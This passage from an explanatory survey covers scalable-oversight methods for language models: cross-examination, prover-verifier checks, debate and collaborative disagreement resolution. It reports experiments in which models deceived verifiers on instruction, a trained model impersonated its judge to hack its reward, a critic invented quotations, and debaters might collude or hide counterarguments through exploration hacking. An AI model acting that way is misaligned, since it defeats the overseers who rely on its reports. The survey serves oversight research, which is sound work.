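A random check is much more useful if it tests the whole claim at once. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use the example of a model that multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and reports the result as C. Rusins Freivalds published a check in 1977 that is faster than recalculating everything. The checker multiplies a random list of zeros and ones, t, by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times t. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ with a probability of at least one half.

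For instance, suppose the true product is

```
19  22
43  50
```

and the model reports 51 in place of 50. The lists (0, 1) and (1, 1) bring in the second column and expose the error. The lists (0, 0) and (1, 0) miss it. A false claim therefore has a 50% chance of passing one check and about a 3% chance of passing five, whatever the size of the tables.

Several small checks can work better than one complete check if people are more likely to make mistakes on the complete one. With tables of 20 rows and 20 columns, and assumed rates of human error, five small checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. For a full recalculation, the figures are 6.2% and 93.8%, so only the small checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong product below 5%. This result depends on the assumed error rates. If the full recalculation were a little easier, it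 would also keep that risk below 5%.

Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks, and most disagreements between agents don't come with a complete list of requirements or a test like Freivalds'. Distinguishing evidence from clarification is still useful without exact numbers. In the database example, a recent test restore could show that the claimed restore speed is false, but agent A's explanation of why restores are quick probably would not.

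### Cross-examining a language model

When a judge questions a language model, the chance that the questions will expose an error is usually unknown. The hope is that a model that has made a false claim will contradict itself. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an early experiment with ChatGPT and other models of the time. An examiner model questioned the model that had made a factual claim. It could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before it judged the claim correct or incorrect. The examiner had no access to outside sources, and in most of the tests it was the same model as the respondent, with a different prompt.

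On PopQA, a set of questions about less familiar facts, more than half of ChatGPT's claims were false. The examiner ran three examinations of each claim and took the majority verdict. It rejected 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 36% of the false claims. Without follow-up questions, GPT-3 caught 6 to 10 percentage points fewer of its own false claims.

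Cohen and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which the examiner wrongly accepted a claim. In about 80% of them, the respondent had given the examiner further false information. In one exchange, the respondent claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices and, when questioned, added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each, but the two false answers are consistent because both are true of a cube.

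A mathematician could still catch this error. In any such solid, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. If the respondent correctly said that an octahedron has 12 edges and eight faces, the claimed eight vertices would give 4. But the questioner has to know the formula, and the respondent has to get the edges and faces right. Vlastos assumes that the respondent always has such true beliefs, but a model may not. If its false beliefs all support one another, the questioner can't find a contradiction among them.

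Useful questions are also hard to write. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts simple statements from a model's explanation and turns them into yes-or-no questions. In one example, two people are at a charity dinner, one donating items and the other handing out flyers. When asked who is giving, a model picks the person with the flyers, although it wrote in its explanation that the other person is "giving items". The system's question is whether donating items implies giving. In a small test with 20 starting questions, 45% of the questions from the system's best version could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer, compared with 38% of those a language model wrote without the extraction step.

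Villa and colleagues warn that a model's explanation can be consistent without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model actually reached its answer.

### Prover-Verifier Deliberation

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) ran a similar exchange with models from early 2026. In their protocol, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, the prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five short claims. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. If the verifier accepts and the prover has never changed its answer, the system treats the answer as reliable. It can withhold other answers or pass them to a person or a stronger model. The protocol is meant to identify which answers to trust, and it can do this without making the prover more accurate.

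The tests used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many more subjects and is much harder. "Coverage" in the table is the share of questions on which the verifier accepted an unchanged answer.

| Test | Prover / verifier | Accuracy overall | Coverage | Accuracy if accepted | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
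| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 76.8% | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 77.8% | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

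On GPQA, the Claude and GPT verifiers' verdicts were informative. The Gemini verifier's were less informative, since over 90% of the answers it did not accept were correct. The exact figures deserve little weight. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc later reported 93.5% accuracy at 55% coverage for the same Claude pair on GPQA. They also left out the comparison for Opus and Sonnet, because the records don't show which answers changed.

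On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted were less accurate than the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. They describe this result as a warning sign that a system can detect without knowing the correct answers. That seems wrong, because comparing the accuracy of the two groups requires the correct answers, which a user who saw only the verdicts would not have.

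Questioning also did not clearly beat the simpler method of asking a model the same question repeatedly and accepting only unanimous answers. Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times on 72% of GPQA questions, and those answers were right 91.5% of the time. The dialogue used about three model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods also caught different errors. The verifier did not accept 8 of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet gave all eight times. Answers that were unanimous and also accepted by the verifier were right 96.3% of the time and covered 54% of the questions.

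These tests assume that the prover is trying to answer correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defense and that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes (7 out of 47, or 15%), perhaps because honest mistakes tend to fall on harder questions. Sonnet may also be bad at deceiving, as GPT-4 was in 2023, so the low rates are weak evidence about a model that has learned to deceive.

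### Errors that a model repeats

Asking a model the same question again doesn't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such a mistake a self-consistent error. They asked each model a question 15 extra times, with some randomness in the output, and counted an error as self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew larger, their other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

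Methods that look for variation between answers can't find such errors. On a small Llama model, one of these methods scored 0.88 at detecting inconsistent errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.46 at detecting self-consistent ones.

Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is one comparison, and Llama was larger as well as from a different family. Llama also didn't necessarily get the other 90.4% right, since it could have made a different mistake or answered inconsistently. But a questioner that doesn't share the respondent's false belief at least has a reason to ask about it.

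Tan and colleagues also tested whether a second model can help to detect these errors. They did not have it ask questions. Instead, they trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer, and combined this with a similar classifier for the first model. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the first model's classifier alone scored 0.825. Adding a second model gave these scores:

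| Second model | Same family (Qwen) | Different family (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (3 billion parameters) | 0.836 | 0.845 |
| Large (70 or 72 billion) | 0.869 | 0.879 |

Using a questioner from a different model family helped a little, and using a larger model helped more. This fits the results from Humanity's Last Exam, where a verifier with too little knowledge was no use. For disagreements between agents, the best questioner is therefore probably a model from a different family that is at least as capable as the respondent. In scalable oversight the judge is less capable than the respondent, but it could still appoint a strong questioner from another family. That questioner should press for answers that can be checked against a document, a calculation or a test result, because questions about a consistent false story may never expose it.

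## Debate before a judge

Debate rewards a second model for bringing up what a dishonest consultant would leave out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models whose answers people can't check directly.

### The rules of the game

The basic version has two models and a human judge:

1. Both models see the same question.
2. Each model states an answer.
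3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the model that said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither model can profit by helping the other.

After training, developers can stop at step 2 and simply use the answer.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska without knowing about the faster service, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind.

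If Alice had answered Bob with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she would have lost for admitting that Alaska was not the best answer. A debater can't withdraw an answer and try another, as Laches could with his definitions. Irving and colleagues care about how the models behave at the end of training, when each should start a debate with its best answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, telling the truth is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. Their rules let both models give the same answer, but many experiments assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether the honest one wins.

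### How a debate narrows to one step

Irving and colleagues show how a debate could settle the number of primes in a range too large for the judge to count. For a small example, suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice then splits that half the same way.

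```
1-16: 7 primes            false
├─ 1-8: 4                 true
└─ 9-16: 3                false  (Bob's choice)
   ├─ 9-12: 1             true
   └─ 13-16: 2            false  (Bob's choice)
      ├─ 13-14: 1         true
      └─ 15-16: 1         false  (Bob's choice)
         ├─ 15 is prime   false  (Bob's choice)
         └─ 16 is not     true
```

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, and that 15 is not prime. If Alice had claimed 6 and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false half to choose.

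Doubling the range adds one more split. A debate about the primes up to 2²⁰ (about a million) takes 20 splits, and one about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100. The debate follows a single path through a tree that nobody could read in full, as a game of Go follows one path through all the possible games. The path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both players are strong. In particular, Bob has to know which half is wrong.

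### Why a fast judge can decide PSPACE problems

The general result treats the judge as a polynomial-time program, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no.

If Alice makes one statement, x, and Bob can't reply, she can win if there is an x that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). If Bob can reply with y, she can win if there is an x that H accepts for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every."

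By a standard theorem, any problem in PSPACE, the class Shamir's single prover can also handle, can be written as a formula of this kind with a polynomial number of turns. Alice therefore has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes. If both sides play perfectly, the judge only has to run H once on the finished debate.

Shamir's theorem does not cover computations that depend on human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves that two competing provers can still convince an efficient judge for such computations.

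The judge may not need to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, a debate can be set up so that the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(s) + 3 bits to decide. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits.

Irving and colleagues also tested debate in a small experiment. Their judge was an image classifier that identified 59.4% of handwritten digits from six random pixels. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each in total. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player did not have to name a digit in advance.

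### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can make a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Beth Barnes, who reported in 2020 that such arguments had come up in experiments.

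One example uses a very large number, N, which is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that N is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take too long.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob can only guess which, so he has a one in ten chance of picking it. If Alice then divides the interval he picks into ten, his chance of guessing correctly both times is one in a hundred, so he will almost certainly lose even though he knows that Alice is wrong.

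One way to prevent this is to make Alice write out her argument in full. In the protocols of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the problem is. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which a prover goes through a computation step by step. If a cross-examiner disputes a step, the judge rules on that step alone.

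The drawback is that a model submitting a large change to a program would have to write enough detail for a person to check every piece of the code, including the parts nobody disputes.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol keeps the short, branching debate but changes what Bob has to do. Alice is now the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
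2. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimates are inconsistent with one another, or with the final human judgment, in the direction she predicted. Bob loses the same number of points.

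In the ten-interval example, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each claim a 90% probability of being true but still concludes that N is not prime. Alice can't tell which interval contains the factor either, so she will probably pick a true claim, on which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim again, his error will be at most 1 point. She earns very little, whereas she would have won the original game.

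Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, and that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low score using not much more computation than she uses. The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can correctly answer every subclaim her argument uses and that her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a small number.

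Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If 10 of those 40, chosen at random, are found worthless and counted against the drug, the studies split 30 to 30 and the majority disappears. Each favorable study had a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the conclusion was certain to fail, so ρ is 4. A proof in which all 100 steps must be correct is much less stable. If one random step is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

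The protocol rejects a true claim when every way of dividing it up is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail and argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many uncertain judgments. That standard is reasonable for evidence about a drug, but it could exclude a lot of correct mathematics and software, where one bad step can ruin the result.

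The guarantees may also be hard to use in practice. Bob's effort includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed average payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ at 4 and a depth of five, that is 1/4,096, which may be too weak a signal to train on.

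The theorem has changed since 2025. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main proof wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

### Collusion between debaters

Both debaters are often copies of one model, so they might cooperate to fool the judge. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but decided that this would make collusion easier. Honesty can't be measured directly, so both models could earn the reward by telling the same lie. If only one side can win, a debater loses points whenever it keeps quiet about a flaw in its opponent's argument.

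This penalty works only if training teaches Bob to respond to it. A model with other aims might avoid trying certain strong counterarguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) addresses exploration hacking in its outline of how a developer could argue that an AI system doing research inside a company is safe.

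One proposed safeguard against collusion between the debaters, Alice and Bob, is to require an "exploration guarantee," which is evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. If Bob is hiding a flaw, he could score higher by revealing it, so evidence that no such improvement exists is also evidence against collusion. A proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further; if Alice's reward hardly falls, exploration hacking is less likely.

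This is a sensible way to look for collusion because nobody has to work out the models' intentions. But Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap. The test also needs a trustworthy judge. In their plan, a model that imitates human judgment decides most debates, and it might misrepresent that judgment to help the debaters. They suggest testing whether the judge model could deceive people in this way, but aren't sure that a model capable enough to judge would pass.

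Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings where a few mistakes can't do serious harm. The research system works in an offline data center that developers regularly reset, and its training continues while it is in use. Even with these limits, they say the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### When a critic helps a weaker model judge

Most early experiments hid a text from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped in this setting, but Elasky and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains over consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge.

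Khan and colleagues also tried letting the judge ask questions between rounds, which made no significant difference to accuracy. Elasky and colleagues got the same result in a preliminary test with a newer model. Perhaps the opposing debater already raises most of the points a judge would ask about.

Elasky and colleagues then tested a setting in which the judge sees the whole problem. One model proposed a solution, and a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own solution with no critic. No model was assigned an answer to defend, which makes the comparison fairer than in most earlier studies.

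The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
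| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution less often after receiving a critique. With the first Qwen pair, the gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer could test whether the critic is better than the judge at this task and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

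A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is a little at odds with the theory, which attributes the benefit to repeated exchange. On these tasks, however, the critic can often show immediately that a program is wrong by naming an input that makes it fail, so there may be nothing left for later rounds to narrow down. Weak judges can also struggle when models argue as opponents. In a July 2026 test, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the weakest judges did better when the models cooperated.

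### Training with debate

Those experiments used debate only to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model, which was its original purpose. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticized her solutions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. For comparison, Alice also trained with the same judge but no critic.

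Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her solutions began to include remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic, and 60% of the way through training, nearly all of them did. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob as the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up.

Alice's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training against the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability of training with debate matters more than the gain of about two percentage points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

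Debate did not make Bob, the critic, honest. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prevented this by penalizing critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words, but a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that models will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. With a weaker judge, Bob bluffed and invented quotations. Letting Alice reply made that judge more reliable, so rebuttals may be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest.

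The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers, and in one test told Bob to mislead the judge as well. Training overrode Alice's instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. Bob kept fabricating errors when the judge was weak. Alice's recovery is encouraging about incentives but is little evidence about collusion, since a prompt is much easier to override than an aim the model has learned.

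### Human judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear. Carro and colleagues tested this by recruiting human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also tested language models as judges, without giving them any beliefs beforehand.

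| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Human judges' accuracy did not improve after consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultancy group started about 10 points higher than the debate group, so the difference between the groups' final scores is smaller than the difference between their changes in accuracy.

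The table also doesn't compare people and models fairly, because most of the models already knew the answers. Carro and colleagues ran another version, closer to the human experiment, in which they told the model judges to hold a true belief half the time and a false one the other half. In that version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did not change significantly. Debate can evidently help some model judges, but it helped different ones in each setup.

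Using several human judges seems promising. When groups voted after the debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

People can also be swayed by rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Both debaters had to stick to the facts of the story. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits the influence of first impressions.

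These rewrites moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to confirm an effect for any single trick. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also never tested debates in which both sides used the tricks. The effects might cancel out if both debaters were equally manipulative, but training would still reward manipulation.

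### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Most of these experiments measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong test. In their trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on school mathematics problems. A judge who believed whatever the model said would therefore be right more than 90% of the time while providing no oversight.

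They propose to measure how much better a model does by telling the truth than by lying. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

where p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the agent argues for that instead. In their example, the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

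Suppose the judge accepts any answer it believes with a probability above 0.5. In the example, the judge accepts both the truth and the lie, so its accuracy depends entirely on the agent. Accuracy is 100% if the agent is always honest and 50% if the agent lies half the time, but the score is 0.29 in both cases. A judge who believed the truthful agent with probability 0.6 and the liar with probability 0.2 would be less sure of the truth but would score about 1.10, a much stronger incentive to tell it. A judge who fully believes every answer scores log(1) − log(1) = 0.

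When two identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same exchange no matter which one is honest, so the score carries the same information as accuracy. The problem arises when researchers compare debate with consultancy, because accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant lies.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and some of the agents allowed to use a calculator. Debate gave the strongest incentive to tell the truth. Consultancy did worse than either letting the judge answer alone or showing the judge a single argument without questions. Talking to the agent seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate, and any protocol that relies on a weak questioner may have the same problem.

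The experiment was small, and the agents lied only because the researchers told them to. The score is an average, so a protocol could score well overall and still reward lying on some kinds of questions. A model in training could learn to exploit those questions, as Alice learned to impersonate the judge.

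## Cooperative resolution and debate compared

The table compares typical versions of the Socratic protocol and the two oversight methods.

| | Socratic dialogue | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks questions | The agents, in turn | Usually nobody; each debater attacks the other's case | The judge |
| What each party is rewarded for | Usually nothing; its instructions are to settle the disagreement | Winning the verdict | Persuading the judge |
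| May a party concede? | Yes, on any commitment | Not its answer | Not its answer |
| What the judge must be able to do | Rule on whatever is still open | Tell which of two opposed cases is better | Think of the right questions and notice evasions |
| What a dishonest party can exploit | The other agent's willingness to concede | The judge's taste for length and confidence, or a flaw too well hidden to find | Whatever the judge doesn't ask about |

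Consultancy can look worse than it is when an experiment makes the consultant defend an answer it would not have chosen. Elasky and colleagues avoided this. Where debate still helped, it was mainly because the share of solutions the judge wrongly accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. In training, each wrongly accepted solution would reward a model for a mistake.

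### The database migration under debate and under a lone judge

In the invented migration case, agent A called a restore "quick", but B's questions showed that it would take 6 hours when the company allows 4. A then proposed restoring the critical tables first, and a human was asked to decide whether that was good enough.

In a debate, A would argue for migrating and B against it. B gains by weakening A's case, so it would probably raise the 6-hour figure immediately. It would also have a reason to challenge assumptions both agents made in the Socratic version, such as that the backup files are readable.

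A could still bring up the partial restore, because it supports the same answer. But admitting that its first argument was wrong would help B, so A might claim it had meant a partial restore all along. Even if B knew of a company rule that allows partial restores, it would have no reason to mention it. The most useful result is a question for the service owner, but the judge would have to choose between "migrate" and "don't migrate", and picking A would in effect set the company's recovery policy.

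If a lone judge questions A, the result depends on the questions. The judge can work out the 6 hours by asking for the restore speed, the size of the database and the time allowed. But if the judge asks only whether anyone has tested the backup, A might truthfully answer that a test last week ran at 200 GB an hour, without revealing the problem. If A then proposes the partial restore, nobody else is there to object, so the judge has to think to ask what happens to the other 600 GB.

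The case favors the Socratic protocol because B is honest, competent and willing to ask questions. If B had accepted "quick" without asking for a number, the debate's reward for finding faults would have been more useful.

### What counts as a crux

Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* (2016), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains a similar technique that people can use to search for the source of a disagreement. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) taught the technique at its workshops.

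Suppose one person believes A and another believes not-A. A double crux is a second statement, B, that meets three conditions:

- The two people also disagree about B.
- The first person would give up A on learning that B is false.
- The second person would give up not-A on learning that B is true.

Sabien's example is a disagreement over whether middle school students should wear uniforms. B might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Once they find B, both people agree on what would settle the argument. If B is too vague to check, they can keep looking for cruxes beneath it until they reach one they can research or test.

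The participants first define their terms and choose a specific case. Each person then lists their cruxes, and they compare lists. When they find a shared crux, they imagine each possible outcome to check that it would change their minds. A later version of *Double Crux* uses the example of Alice, who wants more spending on space exploration, and Bob, who calls it a waste. It suggests that they ask what they would have to know about the universe to answer the question confidently.

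In the migration case, "a full restore is quick enough" is a crux for A but may not be one for B, who could have other reasons to oppose the migration. Once A changes its plan, the double crux is "restoring the critical tables first is good enough". If the company accepts this, B drops its objection; otherwise, A drops its plan.

However, this crux is a matter of policy. Sabien assumes that almost any well-defined question has a true answer, but a question about the company's priorities may not have one until somebody sets them. The technique also requires good faith and a readiness to be wrong. Some people have no single crux. A person might have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough, so refuting one wouldn't change their mind.

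Sabien calls the post a "folk recipe" and does not test the method against ordinary discussion, so the post offers a good definition of what to look for but no evidence that looking for it works.

### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues adapt the idea to language models in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Their protocol, Disagreement Resolution, has five steps:

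1. Two models, called consultants, answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. The protocol continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each consultant reads the other's latest answer and reasoning. It lists every conflict it finds, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says which side has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each consultant keeps its answer or adopts the other's. It then rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
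4. If the answers now match, the discussion stops. Otherwise, the consultants repeat steps 2 and 3, for up to five turns.
5. A judge reads the final positions and picks an answer. It may reject an answer that both consultants support.

In one example, the consultants had to make 24 using each of the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 once, and pick the correct intermediate result from a list. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, but its calculation, 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, never produces a 6 and leaves out one of the sevens.

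After reading each other's reasoning, both consultants switched sides. Claude gave up its correct answer, 3/7, partly because it now considered its solution "overly complex". Both switched back on the next turn. On the third turn, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again, while Claude kept that answer and noted that GPT-4o's calculation used only three of the four numbers. The judge accepted the shared answer.

The protocol is Socratic in that the consultants look for the source of their disagreement and may concede. But each consultant fills in a fixed form about the other's reasoning instead of asking questions, and can overlook an awkward point, as both did with the missing seven for two turns. A questioner could have asked GPT-4o to show where it used each number. The judge also stays out of the discussion until the end.

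The protocol also uses a looser idea of a crux than Sabien does. Jiang and colleagues ask for every conflict in their prompt, and neither consultant has to say which conflict would change its answer.

### Three endings and a formula

The discussion can end in three ways. In a *truth consensus*, both consultants settle on the correct answer. In an *agreement trap*, both settle on the wrong one. In a *disagreement collapse*, they still disagree after the last turn. Debate always ends in disagreement collapse because neither side can change its answer.

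Jiang and colleagues use these endings to estimate the judge's accuracy. In slightly simplified form:

accuracy ≈ (1 − a) × T + (1 − d) × q × D

T is the share of disputes that end in a truth consensus, and D is the share that end in disagreement. The judge rejects an agreed answer with probability a. When the consultants still disagree, the judge rejects both answers with probability d, and otherwise picks the right one with probability q.

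Suppose that 60% of disputes end in a truth consensus, 30% in an agreement trap and 10% in disagreement. The judge accepts 99% of agreed answers and picks at random when the consultants disagree. Its accuracy is about 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 64.4%. If it always chose correctly when the consultants disagreed, its accuracy would rise only to 69.4%. In a debate, where every dispute ends in disagreement, the same improvement would raise the judge's accuracy from 50% to 100%.

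The judge's skill therefore matters little when the consultants usually agree. This makes the protocol attractive for weak judges, but it also gives a good judge few chances to correct the consultants.

Under another of the paper's theorems, advice of any kind can be guaranteed to help a judge only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. The proof uses two advisers with no skill who always settle on the first one's answer. That answer is right half the time, so a judge who would have done better alone does worse by following them.

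### Results against debate

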